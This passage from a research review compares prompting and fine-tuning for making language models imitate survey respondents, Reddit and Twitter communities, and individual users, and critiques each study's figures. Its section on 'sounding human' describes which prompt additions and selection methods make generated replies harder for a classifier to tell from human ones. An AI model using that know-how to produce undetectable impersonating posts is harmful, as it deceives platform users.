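Even so, the improvement was modest. Nearly all the models moved closer to the groups, but the groups' scores mostly rose by similar amounts, so those a model had represented worst were still behind. The models' unprompted answers were an especially poor match for people over 65, the widowed and frequent churchgoers.

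The two studies' findings are compatible because their methods differed. Santurkar and colleagues gave the models one fact about a person, while Argyle and colleagues gave up to ten. Santurkar and colleagues also asked about contested issues instead of votes, and they included instruction-tuned models. One of these, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. The models in both studies are long out of date.

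### Subreddits and newer models

In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) tested models on 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits, such as r/Parenting and r/childfree, using topics that both members of a pair discussed. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each side, with the subreddits' names hidden. GPT-4o wrote four-option multiple-choice questions and marked the answer each community would give. It also wrote short open questions with an answer from each side, for use as examples in prompts.

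Thirteen instruction-tuned models then answered under five conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Question only | Forum's name | Examples, other topics | Examples, same topic | Name and same-topic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.9 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 53.2 | 58.7 | 57.3 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 62.0 | 53.6 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
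| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.1 | 33.0 | 31.9 | 34.0 | 36.6 |

The best score was 64.6%, but the same model got 54.9% without being told which community it was answering for, so the prompt added about ten points. A score above 50% is possible without that information only because the two communities sometimes share an answer. Every kind of prompt lowered the smallest Llama's score.

Claude did best when given only the subreddit's name, which suggests that it had already learned a lot about these subreddits. Most of the other models did better with examples on the same topic. That advantage may be inflated, because GPT-4o wrote the examples and the test questions together from the same comments, so an example could nearly reveal the answer. Increasing the number of examples from 12 to 36 made almost no difference for most models.

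Chen and colleagues compare the best model's 65% with an accuracy of 81% for people, but the comparison is unfair. The human figure appears to be an agreement score of 0.815 between four volunteers and GPT-4o, corrected for chance agreement. The volunteers also chose between two options, while the models chose among four. The test shows that models make many mistakes about subreddits, but it doesn't measure how far they fall short of a knowledgeable person.

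Newer models still have this problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of drawing silicon samples from GPT 5.4. The faster method was at least as accurate as the slower one, but both samples differed meaningfully from real people, much as Pew found with Claude Opus 4.6. Thin prompts sometimes help. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on a European survey in which adding a country's name raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52. It also cites a review of 25 studies that found mixed results.

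### Life stories

When a few facts leave too much open, a builder can supply a whole biography. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, had base models write about 10,000 backstories in reply to the request "Tell me about yourself." One begins with a narrator in their sixties who grew up poor in the backwoods and remembers their mother spending the narrator's whole allowance on roses. The story doesn't state most of the traits a pollster would want, but it implies several and is told in a personal voice.

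Moon and colleagues then had to find stories that fitted the people in a real survey. They put demographic questions to each simulated person several times, which gave a probability for every trait. They scored the fit between a real respondent h and a simulated person v by multiplying those probabilities:

w(h, v) = Π (over traits) P(v has the same trait as h)

The simplest version of the method picks the story with the highest w for each respondent, then places that story and the respondent's demographic traits before the survey questions.

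The gains were small. Across two base models and three Pew surveys, the best life-story method brought the answers closer to the public's than the best thin prompt did in five of six comparisons, by about 10% at most, and did worse in the sixth. The paper's headline improvements of 18% and 27% correspond to a different comparison, between carefully matched stories and randomly assigned ones. With Llama 3, the distance from the real answers was still three to four times the distance between two random halves of the human sample. It was also larger for people over 65 (0.303) than for those under 50 (0.200), so the age gap that Santurkar and colleagues found remained.

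Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, made the stories longer by asking a base model a series of questions from an oral-history project, with its earlier answers included in each prompt. A second model rejected answers that contradicted the story or made no sense. On one survey, this checking cut the distance from real answers by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, and stories of about 2,100 words worked better than stories of 600.

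Kang and colleagues tested the method on questions that members and outsiders answer differently, such as how moral or intelligent Democrats are. The hostility gap for Democrats is the difference between the ratings that Democrats and Republicans give them. They also report an effect size, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of ratings within a party.

| Who answered | Hostility gap for Democrats | Spread within a party | Distance from real Democrats' answers |
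|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 1.63 | 0.74 | |
| Mixtral, list of traits | 0.69 | 1.11 | 0.134 |
| Mixtral, short life story | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.124 |
| Mixtral, long interview | 1.26 | 0.93 | 0.092 |
| GPT-4o with expert summaries | 1.26 | 0.35 | 0.155 |

Mixtral is a base model. In the last row, GPT-4o received summaries of a life story, written by models playing experts such as a psychologist, and reasoned about what the person would answer. Its gap was the same as Mixtral's with long interviews, but its spread was less than half the real one, while Mixtral's was somewhat too large. The two rows differ in both method and model, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference in spread comes from instruction tuning.

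### Flattening

The lack of spread in GPT-4o's answers is a common failure, partly because of how people sample from these models. Suppose 70% of a forum's members favour a rule and 30% oppose it. If a program asks a model 200 times to answer as a member, it should get about 60 objections. But an instruction-tuned model may put almost all its probability on the most likely answer for a single member, so that all 200 simulated members favour the rule.

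*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a case in which a model gave the same answer in all 200 calls, yet correctly put the split at 70 to 30 when asked once for the whole distribution. This fits the finding of Grief-Albert and colleagues that post-trained models estimate better than they emulate. Asking for percentages therefore works well for someone who only wants to know how opinion divides, but it doesn't help someone who wants posts in the members' own words.

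Giving each simulated person a different description does not guarantee varied answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, used an experiment in which 929 people played attackers and estimated how likely it was that new security measures protected one target, the other or both. The people gave 340 different combinations of estimates, while GPT-4.1 gave 19 when prompted with the same people's demographic details.

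Another remedy is to let the model answer in free text and then convert the text to a rating. A method developed by PyMC Labs with Colgate-Palmolive does this by comparing each answer with reference statements for the points on a scale. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, in tests on 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method ranked the products about 90% as reliably as repeating the human survey would and kept a realistic spread of ratings. However, opinions about such products may be easier to reproduce than opinions about issues like abortion.

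### Outsiders' stereotypes

A model can also produce a varied set of answers that no member would recognise. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4, then answered the same questions as a member of each group. A model was speaking as an outsider if its answers were closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers.

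For some groups, the models' answers were usually closer to imitations of the group than to its members' own answers. On a question about what life is like for the group, six measures of similarity and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the problem was smaller for White people but appeared for women and Generation Z. It did not appear when the task was to judge whether a phrase was offensive, but the groups' answers hardly differed on that task.

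In one example, GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, and it answered that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine that blindness affects views on immigration policy in this way. Wang and colleagues trace the problem to training text, which seldom records who wrote it. The words "a blind person" are at least as likely to come from someone writing about blind people as from a blind author.

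They also blame the training objective for flattening, arguing that it rewards the most likely text. This argument is weaker, because the objective also penalises a model for ruling out rarer answers. Since all four models were instruction-tuned, that later training is at least as plausible a cause.

Their remedy for outsiders' stereotypes is to replace the label with a name that suggests the identity, such as "Darnell Pierre" for a Black man, because people's writing appears with their names more often than with such labels. This brought the answers of Black personas closer to those of real members, but did not make them match. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, reduced flattening but did not eliminate it. Neither remedy transfers easily to a forum, whose members have no typical surname.

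Prompting a model with a long life story may work better than giving it a short demographic description. Partisans tend to exaggerate how harshly the other side judges them, and Kang and colleagues checked whether simulated partisans made the same mistake. Llama 3.1 got the direction of the error wrong for both parties when given short demographic prompts, but right when given life stories, whether short or long.

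### Caricature

When prompted to speak as a member of some groups, a general model talks about the group's identity even when asked about something else. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, asked GPT-4 about computers and electronics. It talked about technology when answering as "a person", but mostly about identity and LGBTQ+ activism when answering as a non-binary person.

They define a caricature as an answer that both sets the persona apart and exaggerates what sets it apart. To measure the first part, they train a classifier to distinguish the persona's answers from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic. If the classifier fails, there is no caricature. If it succeeds, they generate two more sets of text for comparison, one about the topic with no persona and one from the persona with no topic, and identify the words that distinguish them. The difference between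 the average positions of those words in a numerical map of meaning gives an axis that runs from topic to persona. The exaggeration score is

(c(persona, topic) − c(topic only)) / (c(persona only) − c(topic only))

where c is how closely a set of answers points along that axis. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means that it might as well not have heard the question.

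GPT-4 was most prone to caricature when it played political groups or marginalised racial groups and when the topic was general and uncontroversial. One practical response is to ask specific questions, which leave the model less room to bring in the group's identity. But the caricature score compares the model's output only with other output from the same model. Real members of a vegan forum may well bring up veganism when the subject is computers, and a model that imitated them accurately would also score highly. A builder who has real posts should check how often members do this before treating a high score as a fault.

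### Too agreeable and too mild

Instruction-tuned models learn to be helpful and inoffensive, and a persona may not override that training. Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025), in *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, studied arguments on r/The_Donald and r/HillaryClinton, forums that supported opposing candidates in the 2016 American election. They removed the last comment from real threads and had GPT-4 write a replacement. One version of the prompt included the real author's comments from the previous year, and others included an invented comment that strongly supported or opposed the forum's candidate.

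More than half of GPT-4's replies backed the candidate when the prompt included a supportive comment, but fewer than 30% opposed the candidate when it included a hostile one. When GPT-4 imitated real users, with real posts in the prompt, almost none of its replies opposed the candidate, even though 22.3% of the users on the Trump forum and 11.0% of those on the Clinton forum had a history of doing so.

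The experiment has flaws. GPT-4 also classified the comments, and the invented Trump supporter wanted Trump "back" in threads from before he had held office. The invented opponent of Clinton had no such mistake but produced the same reluctance. Cirulli and colleagues say the fake comments were hard to tell from real ones by eye, but they only looked through some samples informally, and a numerical comparison of meaning clearly separated the two. Each persona wrote only one reply, so the results can't show whether a persona would drift further towards the model's own leanings in a long argument.

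In every version, under 1% of GPT-4's comments counted as violent, which Cirulli and colleagues attribute to limits set by OpenAI. Moon and colleagues found similar behaviour in instruction-tuned models, which wrote short, vague and evasive life stories. When they gave such models a finished story, the simulated people would do only positive and helpful things. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, GPT-4o rarely chose the most extreme ratings of the other party.

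The usual response is to use a base model, which restores some of the variety but does not restore the hostility by itself. Kang and colleagues tested five base models with long interviews in the prompt and found hostility gaps for Democrats of 0.70 to 1.26, compared with 1.63 among real Americans.

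## Which route better matches a group's opinions and voice

Several studies have compared fine-tuning and prompting on the same group, and their results conflict. For opinions, fine-tuning does much better than pasting a community's comments into the prompt, but only about as well as naming the community in the prompt. For voice, fine-tuning does much better than prompting in one study, but in another it helps some models and makes others worse. Much of the conflict comes from differences in which prompts researchers compared with fine-tuning and what they counted as a good imitation.

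### Opinions in political and diet forums

In *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT*, researchers at the University of Southern California tested both routes on five political subreddits and three diet subreddits. The political ones ranged from r/Liberal to r/AskThe_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters.

The researchers sorted the forums' comments by topic and kept the topics that nearly all the forums discussed, such as abortion and vaccines. For each topic, they gave GPT-4o 50 comments from each forum and asked for five questions that the forums would answer differently. Three were open questions, and GPT-4o wrote a reply of under 32 tokens for each forum. One of these questions was how the government should tax legal marijuana. GPT-4o replied for r/Liberal that the money should pay for public services and health programmes, and for r/Anarcho_Capitalism that taxes should be low or zero to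 prevent a black market. The other two were multiple-choice questions with four options, and GPT-4o marked the option that each forum would choose.

The researchers trained separate copies of two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5, for each forum. They used the open questions for training and the multiple-choice questions for testing, and no test question came from the same batch of comments as a training question. The training data for each political forum was only about 200 to 260 question-and-answer pairs, and training an adapter for Llama took about 30 seconds.

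They compared the fine-tuned models with two kinds of prompt, one containing the 300 comments most relevant to the question and the other containing only the forum's name. They also tried giving the forum's name to the fine-tuned models. They had each model answer every question 20 times and used its most frequent answer. The table gives the average percentage of answers that matched GPT-4o's. The rows marked "new topics" cover topics absent from the training data.

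| Test | 300 comments | Forum's name | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, Llama | 21.7 | 61.6 | 60.2 | 63.0 |
| Politics, GPT-3.5 | 45.3 | 51.2 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Politics, new topics, Llama | 20.2 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 60.9 |
| Politics, new topics, GPT-3.5 | 50.1 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 66.5 |
| Diet, Llama | 27.6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 67.8 |
| Diet, GPT-3.5 | 59.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 | 65.7 |
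| Diet, new topics, Llama | 27.3 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 60.3 |
| Diet, new topics, GPT-3.5 | 58.6 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 62.6 |

Pasting comments into the prompt did worst in every row, but little can be inferred about the comments' content from Llama's scores with this method. On politics, Llama scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers noticed that much of its output was unrelated to the question, which suggests that the model could not handle such a long prompt. Shorter prompts can work better, as a dozen brief examples did in STEER-BENCH.

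Fine-tuning beat naming the forum in the prompt in six of the eight rows, but only once by more than 4 points. Combining the two gave the best result in every politics row. In the diet rows, adding the name to a fine-tuned model's prompt lowered its score by at most 1.4 points. The researchers suggest that a name can lead the model to draw on outdated or stereotyped knowledge that conflicts with its fine-tuning, though drops this small may need no explanation.

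The tests were too small to separate the two methods. Each political forum had about 23 to 30 questions in the main test, so one answer could move its score by 3 or 4 points. Across all five forums, Llama's 1.4-point advantage from naming is about two answers out of roughly 140. An average near 60% on that many answers has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 4 points. The diet tests had about twice as many answers, and fine-tuning led in all four rows, but by no more than 3.4 points. CommunityLM's lead over a prompted GPT-3 was similarly small, at about one item in 30.

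The answer key may also be unreliable. The researchers asked people who knew the subject to read the forums and answer a sample of the questions. These readers agreed with GPT-4o on 75% of the questions for r/Liberal, 55% for r/Conservative and 50% for r/EDAnonymous, a support forum for people with eating disorders. The researchers call this strong agreement for most of the forums, which seems generous. GPT-4o may have misread the comments, or some questions may have no single answer that represents the forum. The researchers had also tried to survey members directly, but moderators removed the posts and some subreddits banned the researchers' accounts.

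Using GPT-4o to write both the training answers and the test answers probably favours fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model can improve its score by learning the patterns in GPT-4o's answers about a forum, including GPT-4o's mistakes, and the researchers acknowledge that this could inflate the results. But the naming method may have benefited too. GPT-4o saw the forums' names along with the comments, and it may have used prior knowledge of the forums despite instructions to ignore it. If its answers drew on a stereotype of r/Conservative, another model prompted with the same name could easily produce the same answers.

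The table also lacks a score for a model without fine-tuning that received neither comments nor a name. Such a model might do quite well. For example, one diet question asks for a realistic rate of weight loss, and a model can choose 0.5 to 2 pounds a week over 5 pounds without knowing anything about r/keto. Models in STEER-BENCH also got many answers right without knowing the community. A score of 60% may therefore reflect a good deal of general knowledge and only a little knowledge of the forum.

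### Training on posts or on people's answers

Those models learned from answers, though a machine had written them. Fine-tuning on ordinary posts seems to be a less direct way to teach opinions. The full set of SimBench scores from Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, who trained on Bluesky posts, shows small or uneven gains:

| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Minitaur | 13.2 | 12.5 |
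| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −34.9 | −26.9 |

Minitaur is a version of Llama that other researchers had already trained to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. It scored 13 points higher than ordinary Llama before either had trained on any Bluesky posts, so training on people's choices had helped far more than the posts did. The 25 adapters for each model also varied widely, and for Llama their standard deviation was 4.5 points, nearly four times the average gain. SimBench uses data from many human studies, so these scores don't measure whether an adapter learned the opinions of the Bluesky users it imitates.

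Training on real people's answers also had a large effect in the attacker experiment by Wang and colleagues. With demographic prompts, GPT-4.1 had produced only 19 combinations of beliefs, compared with 340 from people. After they fine-tuned it on the responses of about 30 participants, it produced 244 or 374, depending on how they chose the participants. The distance between the model's beliefs and people's fell by at least half for every ethnic group, although the match remained closest for White participants.

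Fine-tuning also made the simulated attackers more sensible. The prompted model almost always attacked the target it had just rated most likely to be protected, which real participants did only 24.7% of the time. Models fine-tuned on a quarter of the participants from all eight versions of the experiment did so 23.8% and 24.4% of the time.

But varied answers can still be wrong. The model with 374 combinations, more than the real participants had, reproduced none of the 13 statistically significant results in the original experiment. The best model, trained on data from about 115 people, reproduced 10 of the 13 and added three that the human data did not support. Training on a small sample of members can therefore restore much of the variety lost through prompting without making the model a reliable guide to why members answer as they do. The evidence comes from one experiment on one commercial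 model, and the participants were ordinary American adults with no community in common.

### The voice of six diet communities

Chu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the subreddit test, trained on raw posts to reproduce a community's voice. From 2.6 million tweets about dieting, weight loss and eating disorders, they identified six communities, ranging from one that promotes eating disorders to one that campaigns against it. They trained one Llama 3 model for each community on up to 10,000 of its tweets.

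The researchers asked each model what it would tweet about 27 topics, such as fasting. Few of the training tweets named these topics, because the researchers had removed the hashtags. They also discarded any generated tweet that closely resembled a real one. Unlike CommunityLM's test, which had many copied tweets, this test therefore measured whether the models could extend a community's way of talking to new subjects.

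Researchers compared a fine-tuned model with a general model that they gave 250 of the community's tweets and asked to speak like a member. An expert on eating disorders in social media then saw 300 pairs of tweets, one from each model, and chose the tweet in each pair that fitted the community better. The expert considered slang, themes, capitalisation and coherence, and preferred the fine-tuned model's tweet in 248 pairs, or 83%. The margin is large, but it reflects one person's judgement.

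The fine-tuned models also did better when tested with a classifier trained to identify which of the six communities a tweet came from. The classifier scored 0.74 on real tweets, 0.53 on the fine-tuned models' tweets and 0.40 on the prompted model's tweets. Guessing would have scored about 0.17, so pasting tweets into the prompt did help the model imitate each community, but less than fine-tuning did.

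Chu and colleagues also measured the Fréchet distance between real and generated tweets, which is smaller when the two sets match more closely. The method converts each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the average and spread of the two sets.

| Community | Prompted with tweets | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-eating disorder | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Body image | 1.25 | 0.74 |
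| Keto and diet | 1.19 | 0.50 |
| Anti-eating disorder | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Healthy lifestyle and weight loss | 1.11 | 0.82 |
| Weight-loss drugs | 0.90 | 1.99 |

Fine-tuning came closer for five of the six communities. For the sixth, whose members discuss drugs such as Ozempic, it more than doubled the distance. Chu and colleagues don't explain this exception when they report these figures, so it is hard to predict which other groups might also be exceptions. The fine-tuned models also matched the emotions and toxicity of the real tweets more closely for most communities.

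The evidence about harmful content is much weaker. Two specialists read 360 tweets, 120 each from real users, the fine-tuned models and the prompted model. They looked for tweets that promoted unhealthy dieting or treated bodies as objects, and sorted them into three types. Chu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reproduced the mix of types better than prompting did. But the specialists agreed on only 41 harmful tweets, an average of fewer than five for each type from each source. Their agreement on whether a tweet was harmful was also modest (0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

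The fine-tuned models then answered each question in an eating disorder screening questionnaire 50 times. The model of the pro-eating disorder community scored 45.0 for concern about weight and body shape, the keto model scored 33.3, and the other four scored between 13.3 and 16.7. The two highest-scoring models also met all three of the questionnaire's other warning criteria. This order is plausible, but there were no members' answers to check it against. The prompted model did not answer the questionnaire, so the results can't show that fine-tuning was necessary. A general model told to answer as a member of a pro-anorexia forum might well have produced the same order.

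None of these comparisons used a prompt that named or described a persona. In the subreddit test, prompting with pasted comments matched the group's opinions much less well than prompting with the forum's name. The tweet prompt also cut off each pasted tweet at 20 tokens, so it didn't show how longer tweets ended or how long members' tweets usually are. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning captures more of a community's voice than this particular prompt does, but they don't establish that it would beat a well-designed one.

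### Sounding human

Pagan and colleagues built much better prompts. They had nine open models reply to real messages on X, Bluesky and the subreddit r/politics, imitating a particular user or, on Bluesky, a cluster of similar users. They trained a classifier to distinguish these replies from human ones. They started with a bare request for a reply, then added one kind of help at a time and recorded how the classifier's accuracy changed.

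| What they added | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A description of the user, written by GPT-4o | Little change, or slightly higher |
| Ten of the user's own replies | About 2 to 6 points lower |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | About 2 to 10 points lower |
| Fine-tuning | Lower for many instruction-tuned models, higher for several base models |

Lower classifier accuracy means more convincing text. With only the description in the prompt, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The best combination for each model lowered its accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, and in a few cases by 15 to 20. Model size did not help, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights was no harder to detect than one with 8 billion.

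The description may have helped so little because it says how someone writes without giving examples. A model told that a user is sarcastic and interested in tax policy will be sarcastic in its own style, while ten real replies would also show it the user's spelling, punctuation and usual reply length. The added help fixed some obvious faults, such as the wrong number of hashtags on X. After that, average word length became the most useful clue for the classifier, and toxicity remained important.

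More convincing replies were also less similar to what the user had written. Pagan and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On Bluesky, the typical similarity fell from 0.34 with the description-only prompt to 0.28 with the best combination. It fell from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X.

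To examine this trade-off, they generated 20 replies to each message and selected one in two ways. One method picked the reply that a second classifier scored as most human in style. The other picked the reply closest in meaning to the real one.

| Platform | Description only | Most human style of 20 | Closest meaning of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
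| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The table again shows typical similarities to the real reply. Choosing by style usually made detection 5 to 10 points less accurate than the best combination alone. Choosing by meaning greatly raised the similarity but did not reliably make the replies harder to detect. Choosing by meaning requires the real reply in advance, so nobody could use it to write new replies, but its results show that the models could get closer to what people said.

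Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching meaning are competing goals, but their figures suggest something milder. The two methods picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and chance would give 5%. If the goals were strongly opposed, the overlap should have been below chance. A reply's style seems to have very little to do with whether its meaning is right. The paper also doesn't report how similar two real people's replies to the same message would be, so it is unclear how poor a score of 0.2 is. Even one user might answer a post about taxes with a joke one day and a complaint the next.

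### Why the findings on voice differ

Chu and colleagues used a classifier to identify which of six communities a tweet came from, whereas Pagan and colleagues used one to detect whether a person or a machine had written a reply. A generated tweet full of pro-anorexia slang could easily be matched to the right community and still be recognized as machine-written.

Fine-tuning also had less room to improve the results in the second study, because Pagan and colleagues tested it only with their richest prompt. They trained on the full set of users and used the prompt to specify which one to imitate, whereas Chu and colleagues trained each model on a single community, which gave it far more chance to absorb that group's habits.

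The starting model also matters, because fine-tuning helped most when that model wrote like an assistant. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They simulated discussions with an instruction-tuned Qwen model, using short persona prompts in some and adapters trained on Bluesky data in others. A classifier recognised 99.99% of the prompted threads as simulated and 95.3% of the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning helped, but the text was still easy to identify. The prompts also contained no sample posts, the part of the prompt that worked best for Pagan and colleagues.

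In the same simulations, the prompted Qwen characters held almost identical opinions despite having different personalities. On three deliberately divisive survey questions, they began with consensus scores of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.91, where 1 is unanimity. The fine-tuned characters averaged 0.85 and later changed their minds nearly four times as often. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues had no human discussions to compare these figures with, so they don't claim that the fine-tuned characters were more realistic.

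### Partisans, public officials and personality types

The result depends heavily on the task, as three smaller comparisons show. In *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat, an instruction-tuned model, on replies from 16 mostly political subreddits. They tested the fine-tuned and original models, each with and without a prompt that named the subreddit and the post. Sixteen people rated the replies to ten comments on a scale from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned model with a prompt scored 3.87 for credibility, slightly above the 3.71 for real replies. The original model with a prompt was rated the most provocative, at 4.03.

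These results are weak evidence for either route. With so few raters and comments, a gap of 0.16 could easily be chance. The prompt asked for replies that were engaging and thought-provoking, which may be why the untrained model seemed provocative. The researchers also trained a single model on left-wing, right-wing and conspiracy forums together, so we can't tell from the ratings whether it matched any one of them. The paper also describes the training inconsistently, as three epochs on one processor in one place and two epochs on eight processors in another.

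Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, found a clearer advantage for fine-tuning, though they imitated individuals rather than a community. They transcribed 1.72 million words from public video meetings of an American appeals court, a school board and a New Zealand district council, then simulated the judges and officials with three large open models. The detailed prompts included a profile of each speaker, sample remarks and statistics such as how often the person asked questions.

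A classifier accepted 26% to 38% of the prompted models' remarks as the official's own, depending on the model, and 51% to 58% of the fine-tuned models' remarks. A stricter classifier, which had to pick the right official from everyone at the meeting, succeeded on 15% to 20% of the prompted remarks and 23% to 31% of the fine-tuned ones. Many remarks that could plausibly have come from a certain official could therefore have come from a colleague too. However, fine-tuning made the simulated officials run on Llama less likely to respond properly to questions, lowering their score from 0.83 to 0.66.

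Merrill and Srivastava also removed parts of the prompt to see how much each version of the model relied on them. Without the profile, the general models did much worse and often produced generic summaries. The fine-tuned models depended far less on the prompt and often did better with short prompts than long ones. A detailed persona that greatly helps a general model may not help a fine-tuned one, or may even make it worse, which helps explain why results for one method are hard to apply to the other.

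In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) found that fine-tuning models to act out personality types worked less well than prompting alone. They used the Myers-Briggs system, which sorts people by four either-or traits, such as introvert or extravert, and which many personality researchers consider unreliable. They trained two instruction-tuned models on about 582,000 examples, most of them forum posts labelled with the writer's type. The trained and untrained models then received the same instructions to play characters of given types in short scenes, such as an argument about face masks in a supermarket. Three other models read the dialogues and guessed each character's type.

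The judges guessed every trait more accurately for the untrained models, which did significantly better in 15 of 16 comparisons. For Ministral, one of the two models, they correctly identified introverts and extraverts 60% of the time before training and about 45% afterwards, which is worse than chance. However, the judges often disagreed, and on sensing versus intuition they agreed little more than chance would predict.

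Krabbe and Shi suspect that the training data was a bad fit for the task. Forum posts are a poor model for spoken conversation, and in one scene a character harshly criticises someone and then signs off with the kind of affectionate farewell people use online. Personality types may also be harder for a model to imitate than communities, because introverts as a group have no vocabulary of their own, unlike forum members, who share topics, slang and running jokes.

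The table sets out which method did better for each target.

| Target | Study | Comparison | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's usual opinion | *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* | Fine-tuning or 300 pasted comments | Fine-tuning |
| Forum's usual opinion | *COMMUNITY-CROSS-INSTRUCT* | Fine-tuning or the forum's name | Too close to call |
| General human opinions | Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues | Before or after training on posts | After, for three models of four |
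| Variety of beliefs | Wang and colleagues | Training on about 30 people or demographic prompts | Fine-tuning |
| Community's voice | Chu and colleagues | Fine-tuning or 250 pasted tweets | Fine-tuning, with one reversal on distance |
| Human-sounding replies | Pagan and colleagues | A rich prompt with or without fine-tuning | Depends on the starting model |
| Human-sounding threads | Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues | Fine-tuning or short persona prompts | Fine-tuning, narrowly |
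| Credible partisan replies | Pazzaglia and colleagues | Fine-tuning, a prompt, both or neither | Both, on weak evidence |
| Individual officials' voices | Merrill and Srivastava | Fine-tuning or detailed prompts | Fine-tuning |
| Personality types | Krabbe and Shi | Prompting with or without fine-tuning | Prompting without fine-tuning |

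## Which route better predicts what a community approves and removes

A model can write like a forum's members without being able to predict which posts they reward and which their moderators remove. Evidence of how the forum received a post has to come from members' votes and replies and from moderators' removals, because the post itself doesn't record it.

Low toxicity is a poor substitute for this evidence. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to find the most upvoted comments in 15 subreddits by picking the least toxic ones, and did slightly worse than guessing.

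Most studies in this section use models as judges, which take a real comment and predict how the community reacted. The fine-tuned models are usually trained on such reactions. If they predict better than prompted models, that is little evidence about a model like CommunityLM, which was trained only on what people wrote.

### Picking the comment that members prefer

Lin and Wei built CommunityBench from 12,149 items covering 6,919 Reddit communities. Each item has a post, about four real comments on it and a profile of the community, which GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments. In the main task, a model must use this information to pick the comment that the community prefers.

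To know the right answer, Lin and Wei had to estimate votes that Reddit does not publish. Reddit gives a comment's net score, which is its upvotes U minus its downvotes D. They infer U and D from that score and from r, the share of upvotes among the votes on the post itself. Because a handful of votes is weak evidence, they then add k₀ imaginary votes, split in the same proportion as the post's votes:

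estimated upvote share = (r·k₀ + U) / (k₀ + U + D)

Suppose r is 0.8 and k₀ is 10. A comment with three upvotes and no downvotes gets 11/13, or 85%, instead of 100%. To compare comments on the same post, Lin and Wei divide each comment's numerator by the sum of all the numerators. Comments with 30, 12, 5 and 3 upvotes and no downvotes would get about 46%, 24%, 16% and 13% of the community's preference.

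That last step does not use downvotes directly. Even with perfect estimates of U and D, a comment with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes would count as more popular than one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes.

Lin and Wei prompted 17 models, five of which appear below. Guessing would pick the preferred comment about 25% of the time. Rank agreement runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the model put the comments in the right order. Lower is better for the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

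| Model | Preferred comment | Rank agreement | Divergence | Community identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 0.04 | 0.246 | 47.4% |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.17 | 0.114 | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.14 | 0.131 | 84.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.15 | 0.136 | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.01 | 0.113 | 29.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 scored highest at picking the preferred comment, with only 40.3%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence of all 17 models, but its ordering of the comments was almost unrelated to the real ordering. A model that always divided the preference nearly evenly would get a similar result.

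The last column comes from a different task, in which the model saw the comments and their shares of the vote and had to identify the community they came from. GPT-4o was right 84.3% of the time. Without the votes, it kept 92% of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%, so these models apparently recognised communities by topic and wording. GPT-4o could usually identify where a discussion took place and still fail to predict which comment was well received there.

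Models did best with a profile containing the subreddit's raw conversations, worse with GPT-4o's summary and worst with only basic details. They also did worse on communities with fewer subscribers. Both results fit with STEER-BENCH and the other prompting studies, which suggest that a prompted model relies heavily on what it learned about a group in training.

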